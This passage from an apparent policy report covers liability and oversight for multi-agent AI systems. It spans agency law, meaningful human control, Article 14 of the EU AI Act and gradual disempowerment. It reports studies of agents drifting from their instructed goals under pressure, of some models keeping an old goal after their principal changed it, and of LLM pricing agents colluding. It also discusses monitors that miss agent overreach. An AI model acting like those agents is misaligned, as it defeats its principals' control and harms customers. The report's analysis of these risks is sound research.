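The new laws also differ. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that under the German act, courts can order disclosure from companies that are not being sued, including suppliers and software providers. A customer who sued only X could therefore ask for Y's and Z's records, which would help greatly when each company holds part of the trace. However, third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if they fail to cooperate. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals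 word the difficulty a claimant must face less strictly than the directive does. A claim over the same accident could therefore be easier to prove in Finland than in Germany, unless the EU's Court of Justice rules out such differences.

### California's AB 316

Srinivasan explains that under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot use the defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, telling a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

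Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. Its wording seems to cover all of them, since X, Y and Z each developed or used an AI system. The more important gap is that AB 316 does not determine how they should divide the loss. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so X can blame Z for misreading the date even though it cannot blame its own orchestrator's autonomy.

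Other Californian law fills part of this gap. Defendants at fault for the same injury are generally jointly and severally liable for economic losses, while a 1986 ballot measure limits each defendant's liability for non-economic losses, such as pain, to its own share. If the customer proved that X was liable, she could therefore collect the full repair bill from X. But AB 316 does not presume that anyone was at fault or require companies to keep records, and Californian courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

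Srinivasan's strongest point is that without a trace, the customer can't show which agent caused the loss, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. She proposes that regulators require companies to record every handoff and use agent IDs.

### Court decisions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The ruling suggests that such claims can proceed against companies further up the supply chain, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether they were liable.

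The same month, a federal judge in California let job applicants bring age discrimination claims as a group against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. The judge had ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. A supplier may therefore be liable alongside the customers that use its system.

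A third case involved an AI agent in the sense used here. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop through customers' Amazon accounts. The judge thought Amazon was likely to show that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. The ruling was about access to a website, and none of the three cases tested how to divide a loss between companies whose agents had found one another.

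### Agency law and delegation at run time

Agency law governs people, such as lawyers and company directors, who act on behalf of someone else (the principal) and under their control. American law requires both the principal and the agent to be a person or an organisation that can have legal rights and duties, so software is not an agent in this sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) therefore uses agency law as a source of ideas rather than as rules that already apply to AI.

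In the simplest model, one principal instructs one agent. The agent must follow lawful instructions, stay within its authority, be loyal and tell the principal important facts. The principal is liable if it authorised or later approved the agent's wrongful conduct, or if it carelessly selected or supervised the agent. By analogy, X could be liable for letting its orchestrator pick outside agents without any check on how they handle dates.

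Kolt warns against copying these rules too literally. A principal's liability often depends on how much control it had, so the operator of an AI agent could reduce its liability by supervising the agent less. He suggests asking instead which company was best able to prevent the harm and which has the resources to repair it. X could easily have prevented the mix-up by writing out the month, and Z could have done so just as easily by asking which format X used, so this test may point to more than one company.

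Agency law also covers agents that appoint subagents. An agent can usually do this only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the same rule applied to the companies here, X would be responsible to the customer for Y's part in the task, and Y would be responsible for Z's.

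Srinivasan argues that delegation at run time breaks this chain because no person authorised the combination of agents. She makes the same objection to respondeat superior, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, because she thinks the doctrine requires a principal who authorised the specific action.

This probably overstates the problem. Employers can be liable for acts they never authorised, as long as the acts fall within the employee's job. Similarly, the subagent rule requires the principal's consent to delegation, but not her approval of each subagent by name. A clause in X's terms of service allowing it to use outside agents could be enough.

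The customer's argument is stronger when the agents' interests conflict. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal, who may know much less than that agent. If Y's agent chose Z because Z pays Y a commission, the customer would want to know, but perhaps neither her contract nor X's software requires anyone to tell her.

Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that a company's legal duties should follow from its choice to let an agent act without human review, and that companies should agree on who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Agreeing in advance is difficult when one company's orchestrator finds another's agent seconds before using it. The directory that orchestrators use to find agents could solve this problem by listing only agents whose companies have accepted standard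 terms on liability, record-keeping and insurance.

### Agents without a traceable owner

All these rules assume the customer can find at least one company to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*, a 2026 blog post introducing a longer essay, calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Its owner may have died or released it on purpose, or may live beyond the reach of ordinary courts. A shell company with no assets may own it. A long chain of subagents can hide where a task began, and someone may have merged the underlying model with another.

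If Z's agent had no traceable owner, the customer could still claim against X under strict liability or joint and several liability. If she had dealt with Z's agent directly, she might have nobody to sue. AB 316 would not help her find a defendant, because it only removes a defence.

One response is to make the agent itself a legal person that can own property and be sued. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017. In mid-2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. Bills in several American states would instead bar AI from legal personhood.

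Advocates of legal personhood for AI agents argue that it would give an injured person someone to sue and a fund to claim from. Corporations are already legal persons, though they have no body or feelings. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei that the law cannot hold such an agent accountable because it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Lawmakers could address the lack of money by requiring the agent to hold some, which is the idea the essay explores.

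An agent's capital could compensate victims even if losing it did not deter the agent. But Kolt points out that an agent designed to care about its own money could have a conflict of interest with the people it serves, and one designed to value its own freedom might resist being shut down. Legal personhood could also protect people who should pay. If X put a risky agent into a separate company with €50,000, and ten customers each lost €90,000, they would recover only €5,000 each. It seems safer to keep X responsible for the agents it creates or uses than to let it transfer that responsibility to software.

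Compulsory insurance would compensate victims without making the agent a legal person. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, recommends a model based on Britain's law for self-driving vehicles. The insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from the company responsible. In the three-company case, X's insurer would pay the €90,000 and then seek to recover it from Y and Z. Insurers could also charge less for agents that keep good records.

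Insurers have little experience for calculating premiums, though. They would also face many claims at once if thousands of agents shared a faulty model, whereas most car accidents happen independently. And an owner who releases an agent deliberately is unlikely to insure it.

British motor insurers deal with a similar problem by financing a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraceable drivers. The EU directive lets member states create compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for victims of defective products when no liable party can pay. A scheme for agents could charge every registered company a small fee per task, but careful companies would then pay for harm caused by agents whose owners had avoided registration.

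## What human primacy requires

Human primacy concerns the goals that agents pursue and people's power to stop those agents. It applies before agents cause harm, while insurance and compensation pay for harm afterward.

### Goals, authority and interests

"Humans come first" can mean that human goals override the goals agents derive for themselves, that people can always overrule or stop agents, or that human interests matter more than those of AI systems. The principle of human primacy requires only the first two.

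A derived goal is one that an agent adopts as a step towards the goal its principal gave it. Suppose the bank tells its orchestrator to handle loan applications promptly. The orchestrator may derive the goal of clearing the queue by five o'clock and start approving loans before the land registry has replied. The orchestrator should put the bank's goal first, because the bank wanted prompt decisions on sound loans.

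If the orchestrator has misunderstood what the bank wants, it will pursue the wrong goal until somebody corrects it, so people also need the authority to overrule it. With that authority alone, people would still have to catch every error themselves. When an order to stop conflicts with an agent's estimate of what people want, the agent should stop. It might calculate that finishing a batch of payments would serve the bank better, but that calculation may be wrong.

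Whether human interests should rank above those of machines is a separate moral question from whether people should control the agents. A bank employee's welfare matters as much as her manager's, but the manager can still overrule her on a loan. Someone who thinks AI systems may have welfare can likewise accept that people should set lending policy and be able to stop the agents. A bank could also rank human interests above those of any machine and still leave its loans to agents that nobody can stop.

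### Meaningful human control

A system has a human in the loop if a person must do something before it can act. A loan officer who clicks "approve" on every application is in the loop, whether or not she influences the outcome.

"Meaningful human control" is a more demanding idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They cite the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The operator is present and affects what happens, but lacks the information or options to control it.

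Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their definition from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail to respond to reasons, and someone psychologically manipulated by another person may respond to reasons that are not their own. From this theory, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two necessary conditions for control over a machine, which they call tracking and tracing.

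The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, and to respond correctly if those facts change. The philosophers describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Agent B could have a similar flaw. If all the forged deeds in its tests were blurred scans, it might reject blurred documents and accept a sharp forgery. The bank could check by giving B a sharp scan of a forged deed and a blurred scan of a genuine one.

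Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers at A's provider know that A does not check registry numbers but assume the bank does. The bank's head of lending knows that she is responsible for the loans but thinks A checks the numbers. The system fails the condition because none of them understands both what A can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

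Tracing in this sense differs from traceability, because the bank could have a perfect record of every message even if nobody had understood the system when it approved the loan.

This definition does not require a person to approve each decision or be nearby when the system makes it. People can also keep control by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists. A bank could send its panel only the kinds of property documents the panel handles well. People can control a system and still use it badly. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon in an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions.

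For a joint decision, someone must understand how the agents work together. Three engineers could each understand one loan agent while nobody understood how often the voting rule approves a loan over two objections. The head of lending could learn that rate from tests. If the agents of forty lenders developed a shared convention of ignoring overtime pay, probably nobody would satisfy the tracing condition for it.

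### Whose goals come first

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whether a system should track the reasons of an operator, a designer, a legislator or someone else. This matters when agents serve people with opposed interests.

Human primacy requires each agent to put its principal's goals ahead of its own derived goals, such as getting a contract signed. Suppose a borrower's agent negotiates a loan with a bank's agent. If both agents treated a signed contract as success, they might agree on a longer loan than the borrower wanted and a riskier one than the bank wanted. Human primacy does not settle conflicts between the principals' own goals. If the borrower wants to pay 4% interest and the bank wants 6%, both are human goals, and the principle gives neither priority.

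Law and contracts have to settle conflicts between the people themselves. Consumer credit rules and bans on discrimination limit what the bank's agent may do for the bank, however clearly the bank states its goals. If a broker's agent serves both sides, someone should decide in advance whose goals prevail on which points and tell both sides, rather than leave it to the agent's default behaviour.

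The loan panel is a harder case because it acts only for the bank, and an applicant may have no agent of her own. If human primacy protected only a principal's goals, it would not protect her. A more defensible approach treats her legal rights as constraints that the bank's goals cannot override. In many such cases, EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision significantly affects them.

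An agent can follow its principal's goal exactly and still neglect the people it affects. In one simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a hospital instructs an agent to give priority to insured patients in an emergency room. Messages from administrators and news of patients' deaths push it to give priority to the sickest instead. The paper counts any move towards treating the sickest first as drift, because it departs from the instructions. This is a reasonable way to measure obedience, but many people would prefer an agent that made that move.

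### Losing a goal along a delegation chain

Even when everyone agrees whose goal comes first, that goal may not reach the last agent in a delegation chain intact. A summary can omit part of it, as happened when a booking agent received a flight request without the departure airport. If each handoff independently preserves a requirement 95% of the time, the chance that the requirement survives *n* handoffs is 0.95ⁿ, or 77% after five and 60% after ten.

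Splitting a request into narrow subtasks can also obscure its purpose, even when every message is accurate. The bank wants to lend only to people who can afford the repayments. Its orchestrator asks agent C whether the applicant's income exceeds three times the monthly repayment. C asks a payroll agent to confirm a salary of €4,200, and it does. The payroll agent may also have a record showing that the applicant's job ends next month, but no agent asked about that. The bank then makes a loan it did not want, even though every agent completed its subtask.

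*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, explains such failures with two ideas from research on human organisations. The first is the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. If agents accept everything that does not trigger a safety filter, small misunderstandings can pass down the chain unchallenged. The second is the "authority gradient", a large difference in status or ability that impedes communication. A more capable agent may make a vague request because it overestimates the other agent's abilities, and the other agent may be too compliant to object.

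Other agents can also pull an agent away from its goal by repeatedly arguing for a different one. Researchers have tested this, mostly with scripted messages rather than live agents.

### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in a simulated investment fund in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts, they told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then traded shares over a series of simulated quarters. Some shares served the profit goal and others the emissions goal, so its trades showed which goal it was following.

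In one version, the agent received news of competitors' success and emails from dissatisfied staff and investors. These messages gave reasons to adopt the competing goal but contained no order to do so. The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested as instructed, then compared it with the share in a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They tested four models with 20 random variations of each setting.

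When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, greatly reduced drift. Pressure to make a change worked better when it appealed to helpfulness, such as by saying the change would help pension funds, than when it was a blunt demand.

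In another version, agents had to pursue profits temporarily as a step towards reducing emissions, then recognise when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares even after 64 steps, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few shares it should have sold. Agents generally failed more by keeping old investments than by making new ones that contradicted the emissions goal.

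Arike and colleagues then looked for a cause of the drift. Filling the agent's context with a single repeated token produced little drift, so distance from the original instructions did not explain much of it. Drift increased when the context contained many examples of the agent responding with meaningless text. This suggested that agents copy patterns from their own history, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that real agents are unlikely to face such simple choices or such persistent pressure.

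Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their score depends on what the fund currently holds, so an agent can recover from an earlier mistake:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments)/total budget

If the agent has $6 million in shares that match its goal and $4 million in shares that don't, its score is 0.4. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

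The results changed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the original instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and some other models identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it fully. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and then continued for ten more, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

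This finding is the most relevant to multi-agent systems, because a capable agent may often take over work from a cheaper one. The bank could restate its goal at each handoff, pass on only the verified facts, and keep the full history for its auditors. Menon and colleagues did not test this remedy. They found that a clearer prompt helped some models, especially GPT-5-mini, but had little effect on others.

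The researchers also tested whether agents would accept a new goal by changing the system prompt partway through a run from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that writes out its reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Human primacy requires agents to resist pressure from others but accept changes from their principal, and testing only their resistance cannot show whether they do both.

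The 2026 experiments used ten random variations for trading and five for the emergency room, where handovers had different effects. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. But they show that a model can pass a test when working alone and fail it after taking over another agent's work.

### Google DeepMind's proposed remedies

Tomašev and colleagues propose ways to keep human intentions intact as agents delegate tasks along a chain. Under "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent must divide the task further until each part can be verified that way. Each agent would pass on only the permissions that the next one needs.

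A "liability firebreak" is a point in a chain where an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. This would limit how far responsibility can spread. In the insurance case, either company X would have had to accept responsibility for the other companies' agents, or its assistant would have had to ask the homeowner before using them.

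The researchers also want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. Too many questions would cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings. They therefore recommend that agents continue routine, low-risk work and ask people for a decision or justification when uncertainty or the stakes rise. If a critical task fails and nobody can reverse it, the agent should stop or refer the matter to a person.

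The paper does not test these proposals experimentally, and contract-first decomposition could make goal loss worse. An orchestrator that keeps dividing the question until every part is easy to check, like a registry number, may drop the part that matters most, whether the borrower will be able to repay for 25 years, because that is hard to verify. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) recommends that people define agents' objectives and record them explicitly. If the bank attached its original objective to every subtask, an agent or reviewer could at least compare the combined result with that objective.

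### How much people can check

If agents refer difficult cases to people, someone must be available to decide them. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each takes 40 actions an hour. If the agents refer 2% of these 2,000 actions to people and each takes three minutes to review, every hour brings 120 minutes of work, enough to occupy two people without a break. Because referrals arrive unevenly, a backlog would build up even if the average rate stayed the same.

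If the referral rate rose to 5%, the company would need five reviewers. Reviewing every action would take 100 people, twice the number of agents. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale.

Referrals also miss some errors. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 actions are harmful, the agents refer 80% of the harmful ones, and reviewers recognise 70% of those they see. People would stop about 11 of the 20 harmful actions each hour. Of the nine or so they missed, four would never have been referred, so hiring more reviewers would not help with those.

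### Evidence on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents on the subject: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two disputed American risk-assessment tools. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" for certain uses of facial recognition.

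Green found that these policies seldom cited evidence that people could do what the policies required. He concluded that most research suggests people cannot do it reliably. He argued that the policies could therefore make matters worse, because a nominal human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the person checking it.

He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A bank could adopt the evidence requirement by testing whether its loan officers notice planted errors before it relies on those officers as a safeguard.

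Later experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, support Green's concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

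Training people to use AI does not necessarily prevent its errors from affecting their judgment. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received wrong advice in three cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice.

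Human review can still improve decisions. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But when people were better at the task than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. The bank should therefore ask its officers to check what they can judge better than the agents can, such as an unusual employment contract, rather than repeat the agents' calculations.

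Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people oversee its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

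In another post in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. This could mean that most requests were harmless, that users had stopped reading them, or both. The figures come from the company that sells the product and mainly concern coding, where people can often undo a mistake. A bank would need to know how many harmful actions users caught, which the figures do not measure.

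### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, detect problems, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

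These requirements, like the Act's other high-risk requirements, apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 supports human authority but does not establish that human goals override an agent's derived goals. It is also written for a single system that someone can stop. If an officer halted the bank's orchestrator, agent D might continue its search and a payment system might complete a transfer that the orchestrator had already ordered. To stop the whole panel safely, the bank would have to freeze pending payments and cancel the permissions the orchestrator had passed on, and it would need its providers' cooperation to do so.

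The reference to automation bias is welcome, but an overseer can know about the bias and still be affected by it. The bank would need results from realistic tests to show that its oversight is effective. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework suggests monitoring how often people override agents and how quickly they respond. An officer who approves 200 loans in a row, taking five seconds over each, is probably not reading the applications.

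### Approval, limits and alarms

People can approve each action, set limits in advance or stop agents when an alarm sounds:

| Method | Loan example | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An officer signs every loan | A small number of severe or irreversible actions | Reviewers run out of time and attention |
| Setting limits | Agents cannot release more than €50,000 | Risks that people can foresee | Agents can pursue the wrong goal within the limits |
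| Stopping on alarm | A monitor pauses payments if approvals over two objections suddenly increase | Reversible actions with clear warning signs | Harm continues until the system stops |

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) supplies a vocabulary for limits on delegation, which can depend on a condition, expire at a certain time, pass through only a fixed number of agents, or require approval from several principals. The bank could let B search the land registry only for properties in the EU and only until six o'clock, and let it pass that permission to no more than one further agent. The bank could also require two officers to authorise a large payment.

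Restricting an agent's access to data and tools is easier than restricting everything it might do with them. An agent allowed to read a tax return can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Access limits also reduce reviewers' work. If tighter permissions halved the referrals in the earlier example, the same two reviewers could spend six minutes on each case instead of three.

An alarm takes less of people's time, but if stopping the 50 agents took 15 minutes, they would complete another 500 actions. A program can react sooner, but in a test Anthropic published in 2026, its automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases where a coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. People can also misjudge an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

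Agents could also learn when to ask for help. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes Stanford research in which an agent playing a cooperative game learns when to act alone and when to check with a person. This might reduce unnecessary requests. But a bank should not let an agent decide alone whether a large payment needs approval, because an agent that misjudges the payment may also misjudge the need to ask.

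A combination of controls seems best for the loan panel. Limits could prevent agents from releasing money, an alarm could detect unusual voting patterns, and officers could decide cases where the agents disagree or the loan is large. The bank can reverse a recommendation more easily than a payment, so it should put the strictest check just before the payment. Bohr's warning about a "governance illusion" still applies if officers see only a button and a final score.

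### Gradual loss of control

A bank can lose control of its lending even if each delegation is sensible. It might first let agents draft loan assessments, then let them approve small loans, and later let them adjust the rule for combining their votes. After each successful year, it might employ fewer experienced loan officers. The remaining officers would still have the legal authority to overrule the agents, but eventually they would not know enough to do it well.

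An opinion piece in Social Europe argues that control means being able to understand, intervene and change direction, rather than having a kill switch. Each step towards greater autonomy can raise productivity and cut costs, but together these steps widen the gap between people's formal authority and their actual control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in the worst case, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future even if no AI system ever seizes power. In the paper's account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs. Competition will push companies and governments to keep replacing people,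 and losing influence in one area will make it harder for people to resist in another.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make individual AI systems follow their users' intentions. People could then use those systems to understand what was happening and protect their interests. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is stronger where competition prevents people from acting on what they learn. A bank's managers may know that it is losing expertise and still cut staff because its rivals have lower costs.

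Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect companies to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work and people to spend more of their time controlling it. They argue that poorly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be good business. This argument is weaker when customers, rather than the company that deploys the agents, bear the losses, or when errors take years to appear, as with a 25-year loan.

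Neither side yet has evidence that settles the question. Claude Code users are using automatic approval more, which is consistent with a gradual loss of control, but they are also interrupting more often, which could mean they are learning a better way to supervise. Even a confirmed loss of skill at one bank would not show that humanity was losing control of its institutions.

The risk to skills is easier to test. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who handle only rare, difficult cases may lack the necessary experience that routine work used to give them. They suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do more efficiently. Almeida and colleagues add that layers of automated controllers can further reduce the room for human decisions. The bank could have its officers assess a random sample of applications without seeing the agents' answers, and run its lending without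 agents for one day each quarter. If the officers' accuracy fell from year to year, or the bank could no longer make loans on those days, it would find it harder to use its authority to stop the agents.

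## Where the four principles conflict

The four principles sometimes conflict with one another, or with a bank's other duties, such as protecting privacy. Engineers can remove some of these conflicts by changing who sees a record or when a person steps in. In other cases, someone has to decide which aim to prioritize.

### Complete logs and private data

An auditor tracing a loan decision would like every company to keep every message. But those messages may include the applicant's tax return, and an agent's written reasoning might mention the illness that explains a gap in her income. Competitors could also learn from these records how agent B detects forged deeds.

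Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose, a rule called data minimisation. It must also delete or anonymise the data once that purpose no longer requires them. The bank can therefore keep logs for an audit, but it cannot keep everything in case it proves useful later. Agent D, which searches the land registry, needs the property's registry number but not the tax return. Its log can use the shared task identifier instead of the applicant's name, and an investigator can still match the log to the bank's records.

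The bank can also disclose a log one field at a time. Its software combines each field with a long random number, computes a hash of the two, and deposits only the hashes with an outsider. If a dispute concerns the registry number, the bank reveals that field and its random number, and an investigator can check them against the hash without seeing the applicant's salary. The random number prevents someone from guessing a short answer such as "yes" and testing the guess against the hash. Reid and colleagues suggest a related method, in which an agent proves that its principal has sufficient funds without revealing the balance.

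Another option is escrow, where a neutral third party holds the logs and releases them only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. The logs would survive if agent B's provider went bankrupt, but a collection of many companies' secrets would attract thieves. The companies could instead keep their own encrypted logs and put only the keys in escrow, which protects better against theft but doesn't prevent the logs from being lost.

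If a company claims that a log contains trade secrets, someone still has to decide what to release. In its February 2025 ruling on the refused phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

Design cannot settle how much data to keep or for how long. Storing a borrower's data for longer helps her prove a claim but also gives thieves more time to steal it. Minimising data can also remove details that later matter, like those that connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's.

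### Prices that rival agents can see

Information that helps customers can also help companies avoid competing. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (1997) by the economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard. They concluded that the published prices had probably helped the firms coordinate.

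Language-model agents can reach high prices without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions did not mention cooperation. The researchers compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. With a unit cost of 1, this price was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.93.

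Two versions of the instructions, run 21 times each, both led to prices above the competitive level. One told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first led to higher prices than the second, with profits close to a monopolist's. A company could therefore raise prices through wording that looks harmless to a compliance officer.

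To investigate the cause of the high prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, but they suggest that plans to avoid price wars contributed to the high prices. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

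Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) later found, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, that two patient agents with full access to each other's past prices charged 22% more than the competitive price, but only 7% more when one agent had less access. With GPT-5-mini, the markup fell only from 57% to 42%, so restricting information did not restore competition.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started with agents like those in the 2024 experiment and changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price and replacing detailed price histories with summaries reduced prices the most. They ran each setting only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

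Visible prices do not always weaken competition. In the same study, pairs of conventional learning algorithms that made full use of the rival's price settled near the competitive level within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that did not took a median of about 600,000 rounds. So a regulator would need to know what kind of agents a market contains before deciding what to hide from them.

Having more sellers may make collusion less likely, but the evidence is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found no sustained collusion among five agents, although groups of three charged even higher prices than pairs. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by language models kept average prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level in markets where firms choose how much to produce.

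Changing the agents' incentives is an alternative to hiding information. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used an index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the instructions that favoured high prices, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents scored 0.57. Warning them that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24, and deducting penalties from their profits reduced it to 0.08. Garra ran each version only seven times. Keppo and colleagues had more success with instructions. Telling GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered most prices to near cost. However, a company that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction.

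*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes that overseers receive detailed logs of messages and actions, while competing agents receive delayed or combined figures or each see a different part of the market. Agents could also use changing pseudonyms, which would make stable partnerships harder to form. Traceability would then depend on a registry that could link each pseudonym to its owner.

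The researchers acknowledge that these measures can undermine one another. Restricting communication could stop an agent from reporting collusion, and scattering information across systems makes monitoring take more resources. Privacy rules may also limit what an overseer can collect when the agents have different owners.

Separate access removes much of the conflict for private data such as planned interest rates, which the bank can show its regulator but not its rivals. It doesn't work for current rates, because borrowers need to compare them and rivals' agents can read the same web page. A regulator has to choose between easier comparison for borrowers and a lower risk of coordination. For consumer loans, it should probably keep current rates public and watch for suspicious patterns.

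### Approval when seconds count

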